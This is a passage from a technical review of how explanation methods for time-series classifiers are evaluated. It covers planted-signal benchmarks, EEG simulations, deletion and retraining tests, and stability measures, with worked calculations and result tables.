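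The maps typically failed by marking nearly every channel at the right time steps, so recall across channels was very high and precision very low. The choice of network affected the scores most, and the attribution methods did not differ clearly. For the LSTM, replacing the points that a method had marked reduced accuracy about as much as replacing random points.

Ismail and colleagues also gave the same tables to an image-style convolutional network, which treats time and channels as the two dimensions of an image. Its maps highlighted the right points. TCN maps were also readable when the table was unrolled into one long series with a single channel, but were hard to interpret with as few as two channels. They concluded that the methods break down when time and channels are combined, but left the exact mechanism open. They did not recommend treating every time series as an image, because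 this can make the classifier worse.

### Temporal saliency rescaling

Since the maps were better at finding time steps than channels, Ismail and colleagues proposed to score the two separately. Their procedure, temporal saliency rescaling, works on top of an existing attribution method:

1. Compute the map for the original series.
2. Set all channels to zero at one time step, compute the map again, and add up the absolute changes over the whole map. The total is the time step's relevance. Repeat for every time step.
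3. At each time step whose relevance exceeds a threshold, set one channel at a time to zero and add up the changes in the same way, to get the relevance of each channel.
4. Multiply the two relevances to get the final score. Time steps below the threshold get a score of zero.

With TCNs, rescaling the plain gradient raised the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.331 to 0.399 for the box in the middle and from 0.225 to 0.335 for the moving box. The rescaled gradient also beat the two other methods in the comparison. Its scores were still far from those of a perfect map. For the moving box, the area under the precision curve reached only 0.326.

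If five of the 50 time steps pass the threshold, the procedure needs about 300 maps instead of one. A variant that zeroes whole time steps and whole channels independently needs 100. Rescaling improved most of the methods, but not SmoothGrad or Gradient SHAP, which both add noise to the input. Ismail and colleagues suspect that noisy gradients are a poor starting point for SmoothGrad.

Combining the procedure with the plain gradient also changes what the map measures, from a value's effect on the network's score to its effect on the gradient. If the score is a weighted sum of the inputs, the gradient is the same for every series, so setting values to zero never changes the map and all the rescaled scores are zero, however much the inputs matter. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline doesn't have this problem, because an input that is set to zero loses its own attribution.

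The box datasets also suit this repair unusually well because one class is shifted up by 1 and the other down by 1. Zero lies halfway between them, which makes it a natural baseline.

### Simulated brain recordings

Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023), in *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, used a more realistic background. They simulated electrical sources inside a head model and calculated the electroencephalogram (EEG) that electrodes on the scalp would record. Each one-second recording had 250 time steps and 62 channels. They trained a convolutional network on three tasks and compared twelve attribution methods.

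| Task | What distinguishes the classes | Accuracy with least noise | Accuracy with most noise | Chance | Maps closest to the planted signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Timing, sign or source of a brief wave | 99.5% | 73.7% | 25% | DeepLift |
| Spectral | Frequency of a burst | 98.0% | 42.0% | 25% | DeepLift |
| Spatial | Left or right side of the brain | 99.0% | 71.7% | 50% | Grad-CAM and ScoreCAM |

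DeepLift compares the activity of every unit in the network with its activity on a baseline input, and passes the differences back to the inputs. Two related methods, layer-wise relevance propagation and input × gradient, did almost as well on the temporal and spectral tasks. Grad-CAM blurred the timing, as expected, because its maps are coarse. It did well on the spatial task, where timing didn't matter, but its accuracy fell quickly as the noise increased. Many EEG networks also mix the channels in an early layer, so Grad-CAM can't be used on them for this purpose.

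These results look much better than those of Ismail and colleagues, but the two studies tested different things. Current from a source in the brain reaches every electrode, so the answer key for the temporal and spectral tasks covered all 62 channels. A map could score perfectly just by finding the right moments, which Ismail and colleagues also found easier. For the spatial task, Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal compared the map's scores with the strength of the planted signal at each electrode. On this task, DeepLift's maps resembled the answer key, but less closely than Grad-CAM's.

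They suggest that DeepLift did well because its baseline helps it avoid saturation. Their baseline was all zeros, which suits simulated data where the signal is added to zero-mean noise. DeepLift's lead may therefore shrink on real recordings that have no such neutral reference.

The study also checked whether the maps were specific to the class by randomizing the class labels, recomputing the maps and measuring how similar they were to the originals. The maps from the plain gradient and several other methods, including GradCAM++ and guided backpropagation, hardly changed. The gradient maps had often marked the right places, and the plain gradient was the most common attribution method in a review of 33 EEG papers. DeepLift, layer-wise relevance propagation, input × gradient and Grad-CAM passed the check.

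Input × gradient passed and the gradient failed, which is surprising because the first is just the second multiplied by the input. Part of the reason may be that gradient maps usually show absolute values, so two maps can look alike even when the gradients have opposite signs.

### Class signals without a location

In the EEG study's spectral task, the bursts had the same range of timings and sources in every class, and only their frequency differed between classes. A map that highlights the burst shows where the evidence is, but not that frequency distinguishes the classes.

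Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi (2023) studied this problem directly in *What about the Latent Space?*. They call a property latent if it describes the whole series rather than particular time steps. In four of their ten simulations, the class depended on whether a short characteristic shape was present. In the other six, it depended on the frequency, phase or amplitude of the main wave. Each of these three properties had a simple version with one sine wave and a complex version, usually with ten. They tested Integrated Gradients, DeepLift, LIME and Kernel SHAP on several networks.

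The networks classified most of the latent properties well. The TCN, for example, was 96% accurate on frequency, 98% on phase and nearly perfect on amplitude. (A standard LSTM was only 52% accurate on phase, so its maps for that task had nothing to explain.) Yet Schröder and colleagues report that the maps systematically failed to produce relevant results when the class signal was latent. They ran similar experiments on real vibration data from machine bearings, where the latent patterns were known.

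A small calculation shows why even a faithful map is unhelpful here. Suppose a network measures how much of one frequency $\omega$ a series contains, with the score

$$f(x) = \Big(\sum_t x_t \cos \omega t\Big)^2 + \Big(\sum_t x_t \sin \omega t\Big)^2$$

and the input is the wave $x_t = A\cos\omega t$ over $n$ time steps that make up a whole number of cycles. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives

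$$\phi_t = \frac{A^2 n}{2} \cos^2 \omega t$$

These attributions add up to the full score, as they should. On a plot they form a row of stripes, one at every crest and trough. A user would probably conclude that the network detects peaks. The frequency is visible only in the spacing of the stripes, which a user would notice only if they already suspected that frequency matters.

The explanations fail partly because a score for each time step cannot show that the frequency was too high. If the analyst suspects that a particular property matters, Schröder and colleagues suggest extracting it first and training the network on the result, so that the scores refer to frequencies, for example, instead of time steps. They also recommend counterfactual methods, which show a similar series from the other class. In their amplitude and phase experiments, the difference between the two series was easy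 to see.

### Does an accurate network use the whole signal?

The planted-signal test assumes that an accurate network uses all of the planted signal and nothing else. Turbé and colleagues object that a network may need only part of the signal and may also use other points. They add that a constant shift, as in the box datasets, lets a network succeed without learning any pattern in time, and they built their own dataset to avoid this.

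The arithmetic of the box datasets supports them. In the version with independent Gaussian noise and a box in a fixed place, each planted point averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The average of $k$ planted points has the right sign with probability $\Phi(\sqrt{k})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. One point gives an accuracy of 84%, and three give 96%. The larger boxes contain at least 875 points, so a network could exceed the 95% accuracy threshold while ignoring almost all of them.

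Ismail and colleagues knew that a network might not need every planted point, and their weighted recall doesn't fall when a map gives unused points a score of zero. But recall is also perfect if a network uses all 875 points and the map marks just one of them, with zeros everywhere else.

A network can also be accurate while using far more of the input than the informative points. Suppose it adds up all 2,500 values in the table. The planted points move the sum up or down by at least 875, and the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only 50, so the network is almost never wrong. A faithful gradient map of this network is the same everywhere and has a precision of about 35%. If a network instead added up all 50 channels at the informative time steps, a faithful map would mark the right time steps but every channel, which is the fault that Ismail and colleagues found.

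Training is unlikely to produce either network exactly, but a highly accurate network could still resemble one of them. The choice of network also affected the maps more than the choice of method did, which would be expected if the networks used the channels differently. The benchmark therefore shows that the maps are a poor guide to where the signal is in the data, which matters to a scientist who hopes to learn about the data from them. It is weaker evidence that the maps misrepresent the network.

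Even the best possible classifier sometimes uses points that contain no signal. In one of Ismail and colleagues' backgrounds, each noise value is 0.9 times the previous one plus fresh noise with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that uses only the first planted value in a channel is right 67% of the time. Subtracting 0.9 times the value before it removes most of the noise and raises accuracy to 84%. The earlier value contains no class signal, so a map that marks it loses precision, even though using that value improves classification. This doesn't justify marking uninformative channels, however, because the channels' backgrounds were independent of each other.

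### Recent tests with simpler signals

In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of channels by using series with only one. Each series had 150 time steps of Gaussian noise, with a level shift, pulse, sine wave or trend inserted at a random position. In each of the eight datasets, the two classes contained the same pattern and differed only in its height (1 or 2) or its length (30 or 60 time steps). They trained two convolutional networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, on each dataset. Accuracy was at least 90%, except for one network on one dataset.

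Even on these artificial series, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and occlusion often scored below 0.3 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In seven of the eight datasets, the maps matched the planted window better for the class with the taller or longer pattern. With pulses of different lengths, for example, the gradient maps for InceptionTime scored 0.73 on the long pulses and 0.27 on the short ones.

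Baer and colleagues take this to mean that the methods really do work better for one class, but the way the informative points were defined may be partly responsible. A network can recognize a short pattern from the plain noise where a longer pattern would have continued. That noise lies outside the planted window, so a faithful map would score lower for marking it. Similarly, the absence of any tall peak is evidence for the class with the lower pattern, and this evidence is spread over the whole series.

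Level shifts caused a different mismatch. The answer key marked the whole raised stretch as informative, but Baer and colleagues think the maps concentrated on the points where the level changed. If the networks also relied on those points, the low scores are weak evidence about the maps' faithfulness.

The same study ran a deletion test on the maps, and it favored the opposite class in six of the eight datasets. For individual series, the average correlation between the two tests' scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, depending on the dataset and class. At least one of the tests must therefore be a poor measure of faithfulness on these data.

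Baer warns of another danger, that the generator may reveal the class by accident. Standardizing the series can do this. Suppose the pattern is a level shift that covers 60 of the 150 time steps, with height 1 in one class and 2 in the other. The taller shift increases the overall spread more, so dividing each series by its own standard deviation shrinks the noise more in that class. The background then has a standard deviation of about 0.71 in the class with the taller shift and 0.90 in the other. A rule that measured only the spread of the 90 background steps would be right more than 90% of the time. A network that learned this rule would be accurate without using the planted window, and the test would mark its faithful maps as wrong.

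### Measuring importance on the network itself

In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish two meanings of "ground truth": the features that determine the label in the data, and the features that influence the network's prediction. They use the second. Their artificial inputs consist of removable parts, and a part's true importance is the change in the network's output when they remove it, as in occlusion. Because the data are artificial, they can generate the same series without the part, so removing it leaves no unnatural gap. The approach also works if the network has learned a shortcut, because it measures importance by the network's own output. They extended the idea from color pictures to black-and-white images, tables and time series, and found significant limitations in nine widely used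 explanation methods.

This is a better test of faithfulness than comparing maps with planted positions, but like occlusion, it gives little or no credit to points whose information is repeated elsewhere. In the earlier example of a model that outputs the larger of its two inputs, 1 and 0.9, the reference values would be (0.1, 0). The test would count exact Shapley values of (0.55, 0.45) as an error, although they correctly measure a different property of the same model.

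In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2025) see limitations both in comparing explanations with an ideal one and in testing the model's sensitivity to important inputs, and they propose an evaluation framework, AXE, that relies on neither. No generator can reproduce a real recorded heartbeat without one of its waves, so most researchers have to alter the recorded series and observe how the network's output changes.

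## Experiments that alter the highlighted parts of a series

The standard experiment is the deletion test, which replaces the points an attribution method scores highest and measures how far the network's output falls. Several attribution methods do much better on this test than choosing points at random. But the result depends heavily on the replacement values, and a method that does well on average can still fail on individual series or a whole class.

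### How the test works

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, use a typical version. It starts with a trained network, one test series and the probability $q$ of the class that the network predicts for it:

1. Rank the time steps by their attribution scores.
2. Replace the top 2% with values meant to carry no information, such as zeros, a local average or random noise.
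3. Run the network on the altered series and record $q$.
4. Replace the next 2% and record $q$ again, until half of the series is gone.
5. Go back to the intact series and repeat the procedure, replacing the lowest-scored time steps first.

A good map should produce a steep fall when the highest-scored steps go first and hardly any fall when the lowest-scored ones do. The degradation score is the average gap between the two curves over the $m$ rounds:

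$$DS = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \big( q_i^{\text{lowest first}} - q_i^{\text{highest first}} \big)$$

The score ranges from −1 to 1, and zero means the order made no difference on average. Other versions compare the map's order with a random one, or track accuracy over the whole test set instead of one probability. The insertion test reverses the procedure, starting with every point replaced and restoring the highest-scored points first.

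The deletion test uses only the order of the attribution scores. In the earlier example of a model that outputs the larger of its two inputs, 1 and 0.9, all four attribution methods rank the first value higher, so the test gives them the same result. Replacing the first value with zero leaves an output of 0.9, replacing the second leaves 1, and replacing both leaves 0. The degradation score is therefore ½(0.1 + 0) = 0.05. This is low, but no ranking can do better on this input, because either value alone keeps the output high.

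### When the score falls but the evidence remains

Suppose a map marks every third time step in the main spike of a heartbeat, and the test sets those points to zero. Little information is lost, because the remaining points still show the outline of the spike. But the series now jumps sharply between zero and its original values, which makes it an out-of-distribution input, and a network whose filters react to steep changes could output almost anything. If the predicted probability collapses, the test counts the drop as evidence that the map found important time steps.

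Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be in photographs. Their network classified 76.68% of intact images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average color, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But new networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information must have survived in the remaining pixels, so most of the original fall came from the damage itself rather than from lost information.

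Their remedy, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), is to compute a map for every training and test image, replace the highest-scored fraction of each image, and train new networks on the altered data. If the maps found the important pixels, the new networks should be inaccurate. By this standard, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation were no better than a random choice of pixels. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy maps, did much better.

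Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained networks are not the network that the maps explain. They argue that if accuracy falls even after retraining, the removed inputs very likely mattered to the original network too. But if accuracy doesn't fall, the original network may still have relied on those inputs, because a new network can learn to get the same information from other inputs. Turbé and colleagues therefore object that ROAR reveals properties of the dataset, such as its redundancy, and not necessarily which features the original network used.

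An artificial example from Hooker and colleagues, meant to show why retraining is necessary, also supports this objection. They generated data with 16 inputs,

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}$$

where the class depends on the sign of $z$, $\eta$ is a disturbance that affects all 16 inputs, and $\epsilon$ is independent noise. Only the first four entries of $a$ are non-zero, so only four inputs contain the class signal. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and then removed the inputs in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 that contain no signal. Accuracy soon fell without retraining. With retraining, it held until the informative inputs started to go. They count the early fall as a mistake by the deletion test.

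But the linear model did use those 12 inputs. The least-squares weights are proportional to

$$a - \frac{a \cdot d}{\lVert d \rVert^2 + 0.01}\, d$$

which is generally non-zero for all 16. The inputs without class signal still contain the disturbance, and the model uses them to subtract it from the other four. Removing them spoils the subtraction. A retrained model can cancel the disturbance using the four informative inputs alone, so its accuracy holds up. The deletion test gave the right answer about the original model, and ROAR gave the right answer about the data.

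*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) also points out that a retrained network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. If a map marked the main spike of every heartbeat in an ECG, removing those spikes would leave gaps, and the new network could recognize an irregular rhythm from their spacing. Accuracy would stay high, which would make a good map look uninformative. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also found a persistent bias in ROAR towards blurry maps.

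### Training on damaged series

To avoid both the unfamiliar inputs and the second network, Turbé and colleagues added noise to the training data. For each batch, they drew a fraction between 0 and 80% and replaced that share of the time steps with random noise, in blocks of one to seven steps. A deletion test that uses the same noise is therefore less likely to give the trained network unfamiliar inputs.

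They considered only points with positive scores, which the map counts as evidence for the predicted class. If the network's probability is $S(x)$ for the original series and $S(\bar x)$ for the altered one, the normalized drop is

$$\tilde S = \frac{S(x) - S(\bar x)}{S(x)}$$

Their main metric is the area under the curve of this drop against the share of the series replaced, starting with the highest-scored points. Call it $A_{\text{top}}$. A large area means that the map found points that mattered. Starting with the lowest-scored points instead gives $A_{\text{bottom}}$, which should be small, and their other metric combines the two:

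$$F = \frac{A_{\text{top}}\,(1 - A_{\text{bottom}})}{A_{\text{top}} + (1 - A_{\text{bottom}})}$$

This is half of the usual harmonic mean, so a perfect result would be 0.5.

They tested six methods on three networks and three datasets. In the artificial dataset, two of six channels contain a short burst of a sine wave, and the class depends on whether the two frequencies add up to at least 60. FordA contains recordings from a car subsystem, some with a specific anomaly. The ECG dataset contains one average heartbeat per patient, and the task is to recognize right bundle branch block. The table gives $A_{\text{top}}$ for four of the methods and for random scores.

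| Dataset | Network | Shapley value sampling | Integrated Gradients | DeepLift | Kernel SHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | LSTM | 0.554 | 0.480 | 0.381 | 0.291 | 0.302 |
| Artificial | Convolutional | 0.757 | 0.659 | 0.626 | 0.335 | 0.312 |
| Artificial | Transformer | 0.943 | 0.929 | 0.652 | 0.362 | 0.407 |
| FordA | LSTM | 0.380 | 0.364 | 0.248 | 0.207 | 0.181 |
| FordA | Convolutional | 0.499 | 0.485 | 0.483 | 0.247 | 0.214 |
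| FordA | Transformer | 0.650 | 0.438 | 0.309 | 0.272 | 0.248 |
| ECG | LSTM | 0.348 | 0.326 | 0.165 | 0.099 | 0.088 |
| ECG | Convolutional | 0.341 | 0.313 | 0.280 | 0.025 | 0.047 |
| ECG | Transformer | 0.619 | 0.581 | 0.441 | 0.150 | 0.156 |

Shapley value sampling had the largest area in eight of the nine rows, once in a tie with Gradient SHAP. In the other row, the convolutional network for ECGs, DeepLiftShap had the largest area, at 0.465. DeepLiftShap is a version of DeepLift that averages over many baselines. Gradient SHAP and DeepLiftShap also beat random scores in every row.

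Kernel SHAP did worse than random scores in four of the nine rows and only slightly better in the other five. Turbé and colleagues write that replacing the highest-scored points systematically caused a larger drop than replacing random ones, but their results don't support this for Kernel SHAP.

This helps explain why the Kernel SHAP and Shapley value sampling ECG maps shown in the introduction differ so much. Turbé and colleagues gave both methods the same baseline, the average series, so the most likely reason is that Kernel SHAP estimated the Shapley values poorly. Twelve leads with 450 time steps each make 5,400 inputs. Unless the software groups them, Kernel SHAP has to fit a separate coefficient for each one, which requires a very large number of altered series.

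Turbé and colleagues go too far in concluding that the drops in their test fully reflect lost information. Their training data had gaps in random places, whereas the test removes whatever the map marks. This may be exactly the main spike of a heartbeat, which random short blocks would rarely remove. The remedy also can't be applied to an existing network. A hospital would have to train a new classifier on recordings with gaps, and that classifier might rely on more parts of the heartbeat than the old one, because any part could be missing during training.

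### Scores as a ranking

Turbé and colleagues also tested whether a point with 10% of the total score on a map accounts for 10% of the decision. They compared the replaced points' share of the positive scores with the drop that replacing them caused, measured as a share of the drop from replacing all the positively scored points. The two shares should be equal if the scores are proportional to the points' effects, but they were not equal for any of the six methods. Turbé and colleagues conclude that the scores work more like a ranking. A point with a score of 0.1 matters more than one with 0.05, but not necessarily twice as much.

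The mismatch doesn't prove that the methods miscalculated. Suppose a model outputs the larger of its two inputs, 1 and 0.9, and replacing an input sets it to 0. Exact Shapley values give the larger input 55% of the credit, but replacing it alone causes only 10% of the full drop. The two percentages always match only if the contributions of different points add up, which is rarely true of a deep network. Most of the methods also measured contributions against an average series, while the test replaced points with noise. Whatever the cause, users shouldn't read the scores as percentages of the decision.

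### Failures behind a good average

*Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo, 2024) examines individual series from a four-channel version of the artificial dataset. Replacing the 15% of points that DeepLiftShap scored highest lowered the probability by 0.66 on average. In two of the four series shown in the paper, these points were concentrated in the bursts and the probability dropped by a large amount. In the other two, the points were scattered over the whole series and the probability hardly changed.

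An average drop of 0.66 could mean that every series loses about two-thirds of its score, or that two-thirds of the series lose their whole score and the rest lose none. A doctor who wants to understand one patient's diagnosis needs to know which it is.

Wei and colleagues therefore plot the distribution of the drops and measure its skewness and kurtosis. They call a method robust if the skewness is strongly negative (most drops are large, with a tail of small ones) and the kurtosis is high (the drops are tightly bunched, with a few far away). "Robust" here means consistent from one series to another, which differs from other uses of the word. On 20 public datasets, DeepLiftShap was the best and most consistent method for convolutional networks, and Shapley value sampling was for LSTMs and transformers. Kernel SHAP had the worst average on every dataset.

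The plots are useful, but skewness and kurtosis can be misleading. Suppose method A causes a complete drop on 98% of the series and none on the other 2%, while method B causes drops spread evenly between 0.8 and 1. Method B causes a large drop on every series, yet method A has the better skewness (−6.9 against 0) and the better excess kurtosis (45 against −1.2). In one of Wei and colleagues' experiments, Kernel SHAP scored very high on kurtosis because its drops were all close to zero. They recommend using the statistics only for methods that already have a good average. The share of series with hardly any drop would be easier to understand.

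The size of the drop also depends on how close the series is to the class boundary, as Wei and colleagues note, so a small drop doesn't always mean that the map is wrong. In the artificial data, the frequencies range from 10 to 50 and the threshold for their sum is 60. A single burst with a frequency of 50 therefore determines the class, and a network that has learned this could ignore the other burst. When Wei and colleagues trained a transformer to give less extreme probabilities to series near the threshold, the drops became more consistent, but the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

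*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) found similar variation in a model that predicts sales. Across 30 series, masking the highest-scored positions first changed the forecast much faster than masking positions in random order, but the standard deviation of this advantage was about as large as its average.

### Replacement values that suit one class

The failures may also be concentrated in one class. Baer and colleagues ran the deletion test on four public datasets with two convolutional networks, ResNet and InceptionTime. On FordB, another set of two-class recordings, the better attribution methods had clearly positive degradation scores in one class but scores close to zero in the other, whatever replacement they used.

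To take this into account, they subtract a penalty from the average score. With two classes, the adjusted score is

$$DS_c = \overline{DS} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big|\overline{DS}_1 - \overline{DS}_0\big|$$

The experiment used 300 series from each class, so the adjusted score equals the score of the worse class. Occlusion maps for InceptionTime on FordA had an average score of 0.205 when zeros replaced the deleted points, the best result for that network and dataset. Their adjusted score was −0.001, so they must have scored about 0.41 in one class and about zero in the other.

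Baer and colleagues suspect that the networks associate some replacement values with a particular class. In FordA, for example, a network might detect the anomaly and output "normal" if there is none. Replacing parts of a normal recording with zeros doesn't create an anomaly, so the output stays "normal" even if the map is perfect. The test therefore can't evaluate explanations of "normal" for such a network.

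Changing the replacement can reverse the result. On the Wafer dataset, the same occlusion maps for the same InceptionTime network had an average score of 0.278 when the test used zeros and −0.204 when it used random noise. Occlusion also has an advantage when the test uses the same replacement value as occlusion does, because occlusion scores are drops caused by that replacement. The plain gradient often scored close to zero or below, which isn't surprising because it measures the effect of tiny changes and the test makes large ones.

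In the artificial-data study by Baer and colleagues, the class whose explanations scored better on the deletion test usually scored worse on matching the planted positions. For example, in the dataset with sine waves of two heights, occlusion maps for ResNet matched the position of the tall waves much better than that of the low ones (0.681 against 0.308), but the low waves scored higher in the deletion test with zeros (0.561 against 0.231).

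One possible reason is that every series in this dataset contains a wave. Erasing it leaves a series that belongs to neither class, but the network must still assign it to one. If the network tends to output "tall", erasing a low wave causes a large drop and erasing a tall one causes almost none. The scores would then reflect how the network handles unfamiliar input rather than the quality of the maps. Replacing the points with noise like the background's, which leaves no obvious gap, reduced the difference but did not reverse it (0.334 against 0.229).

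### Single points or whole stretches

*Don't Get Me Wrong* (Löffler, Lai and colleagues, 2022) compared nine attribution methods on six public datasets with two forms of the deletion test. One replaced the highest-scored individual points, up to 20% of the series, with average values. The other replaced a connected stretch around the highest-scored point, also with average values. Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM, a finer-grained version of it, did best when individual points were replaced, but comparatively badly when a connected stretch was replaced.

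Löffler and colleagues suspect that in many datasets the evidence is spread out, so removing one stretch misses most of it. Grad-CAM's coarseness may also affect the results. Its neighboring scores are almost equal, so its top 20% of points form long unbroken stretches. The highest-scored points of a gradient map are often scattered, and their neighbors still show the shape of the curve. The single-point test may therefore remove more information with Grad-CAM even if both maps are equally faithful.

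Random maps did surprisingly well, reaching 0.57 in the single-point test for a TCN trained on FordB. Löffler and colleagues take this as a warning that the other methods' scores aren't entirely reliable either.

The training method also affected the results. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, gave better results in the single-point test than weight penalties, which keep the learned weights small. In the connected-stretch test, weight penalties tended to help. These differences appeared even between networks with nearly the same accuracy. Löffler and colleagues think dropout teaches a network to use many features, while some weight penalties lead it to concentrate on a few. If so, a change in the test score may reflect how easily that test removes the evidence rather than how faithful the maps are.

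The tests also differ in how they treat negative scores. According to *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, the test by Turbé and colleagues leaves points with negative scores unchanged, whereas another test ranks points by the absolute size of their scores and takes the replacement values from a series of the opposite class. Real values look more natural than noise or zeros, and some newer explainers also use realistic replacements. But values from the opposite class can add evidence for that class as well as remove evidence for the original one, so either effect could cause a drop.

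### What a deletion test can establish

If a map beats random scores, replacing the points it marks, in this particular way, affects this network more than replacing random points does. This is some evidence of faithfulness, but random scores are easy to beat. A map that marked the largest peaks might beat them without using any information about the network, because setting a large peak to zero changes the series more than setting a small value to zero. Hooker and colleagues included a control of this kind for images, an edge filter that does not depend on the network. The equivalent for time series would be to rank the points by their distance from the replacement value.

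A high score is weaker evidence of faithfulness if the explainer was designed to do well on the test. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) presents a method for images that directly optimizes the insertion and deletion curves. This is reasonable for finding the pixels that have the greatest effect when replaced, but the curves then can't serve as independent evidence that the method is faithful in any other sense. The paper evaluates its maps with two kinds of replacement because the scores can be sensitive to how pixels are replaced.

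A low score is harder to interpret. The map may be wrong, but the same evidence may also appear elsewhere in the series, or the network may identify the class by the absence of a pattern. The altered series may also be so unlike the training data that the order in which points are replaced hardly affects the network's output. Whatever the score, neither the test nor the map shows which property of the marked points the network uses.

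More recent work uses better controls, though not consistently. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) tests a classifier that describes short stretches of a series in terms of learned concepts. The paper replaces these descriptions according to three rules and includes random and reversed rankings for comparison. *GroupSegment-SHAP* uses only average values as replacements, but adds experiments on artificial data because the deletion test provides no correct map to compare against.

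The test is most useful for comparing two maps of the same network. If one map does better with several kinds of replacement, in every class and on most individual series, it is probably the better guide to which points affect the output, but few published comparisons meet that standard.

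## Experiments that vary the input or the explainer while the network stays fixed

The explanation of a single network's decision can change a great deal when the window moves along the recording, or when the same explainer runs twice on the same series. Differences between runs must come from the explainer, but those that appear when the window moves may come from the network, and most experiments don't separate the two causes.

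### Measuring the change in a map

*XTSC-Bench* (Höllig, Thoma and Grimm, 2023) combines max-sensitivity, the largest change in the map within a small radius of the series, with average sensitivity, the mean change over the same neighborhood. The average is closer than the maximum to what a user with a noisy sensor would experience. Software can't try every neighboring series, so both numbers are estimated from a sample, and the true maximum may be higher.

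Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, also use an average. They apply ordinary disturbances such as sensor noise, compute the mean distance $\Delta$ between the old and new maps, and convert it into a score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{ERI} = \frac{1}{1 + \Delta}$$

All these measures depend on the scale of the map unless the analyst rescales it. If one method's scores are ten times as large as another's, its distances are too, even if both maps rank the time steps identically. This may have distorted some comparisons. *Metrics and Evaluations of Time Series Explanations* found that SmoothGrad was more sensitive than LIME and Integrated Gradients on a network for recognizing emotional states, but suggests that this was because the other two methods produce smaller scores.

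Methods can also score well on these measures while ignoring the series being explained. In tests that included brain recordings and activity sensors, Sengupta and colleagues found that gradient-based and Shapley-based methods were often unstable, while statistics such as mutual information were more reliable. But those statistics describe how inputs and outputs are related across a whole dataset, so they hardly change when one series does. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that the statistics don't explain individual decisions.

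### When a map ought to change

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) raise the objection from the introduction in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, that a faithful map must change if the network processes two similar inputs differently. Their example is a small network that assigned a point and its neighbors to the same class, although its internal activity for some neighbors looked more like its activity for the other class.

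Their solution is to divide the change in the map by the change in the network. One version uses the network's raw class scores $h$:

$$\max_{x'} \frac{\left\lVert \dfrac{\phi(x) - \phi(x')}{\phi(x)} \right\rVert}{\max\big( \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert,\ \epsilon \big)}$$

The maximum covers nearby inputs $x'$ with the same predicted class, and the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A second version divides by the relative change in the activity of a hidden layer, and a third by the relative change in the input. High values mean the map changed more than the network's response (or the input) did.

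The choice of denominator matters. In the earlier example of the larger of two values, the gradient flips between (1, 0.9) and (0.95, 1) although the output stays at 1. Because the output doesn't change, the output version divides by $\epsilon$ and gives an extremely high instability score, even though the gradient is the correct slope at both points. The hidden-layer version divides by the relative change in the model's one hidden unit, $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, which is 100% because the unit drops from 0.1 to 0. This gives a much lower score, so the hidden-layer version seems to answer the objection better.

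But it has its own weaknesses. A hidden layer can change in ways that have no effect on the output, and an erratic map would then be rated as more stable than it is. The analyst also has to choose the layer. In all three versions, the numerator divides each score's change by the original score, so inputs with scores near zero can dominate the result, and the attribution map of a long recording may have thousands of them.

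Agarwal and colleagues tested the measures on three tables of personal data, such as credit records. No method was completely stable, but SmoothGrad was the most stable when they divided the change in the explanation by the change in the output or the hidden layer.

### The same window in three positions

Balestra, Li and Müller (2023), in *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, tested how moving the time window affects saliency explanations. They used five datasets of single-channel series, including electricity demand and ECGs. They placed each series in one column of a larger frame with four columns and two-thirds more time steps, and filled the rest with random noise. They varied whether the series started at the top of the frame, in the middle or near the bottom to imitate a window sliding along a recording.

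They trained an LSTM, a TCN and a transformer on frames of all three kinds. Then they computed maps for the three versions of each test series and compared the scores inside the original series. Their main measure was Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two maps rank all points in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Without ties, the share of pairs of points that two maps rank in the same order is $(1 + \tau)/2$.

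The experiments used three attribution methods: feature ablation (a form of occlusion), feature permutation (which replaces values with ones from other series) and Integrated Gradients.

| Method | Network | $\tau$ on power demand | Range over the five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature permutation | LSTM | 0.936 | 0.475 to 0.936 |
| Feature permutation | TCN | 0.475 | 0.001 to 0.475 |
| Feature permutation | Transformer | 0.040 | 0.040 to 0.150 |
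| Feature ablation | LSTM | 0.868 | 0.531 to 0.868 |
| Feature ablation | TCN | 0.247 | −0.031 to 0.247 |
| Feature ablation | Transformer | −0.049 | −0.110 to 0.093 |
| Integrated Gradients | LSTM | 0.852 | 0.767 to 0.954 |
| Integrated Gradients | TCN | 0.060 | 0.052 to 0.192 |
| Integrated Gradients | Transformer | 0.026 | 0.026 to 0.315 |

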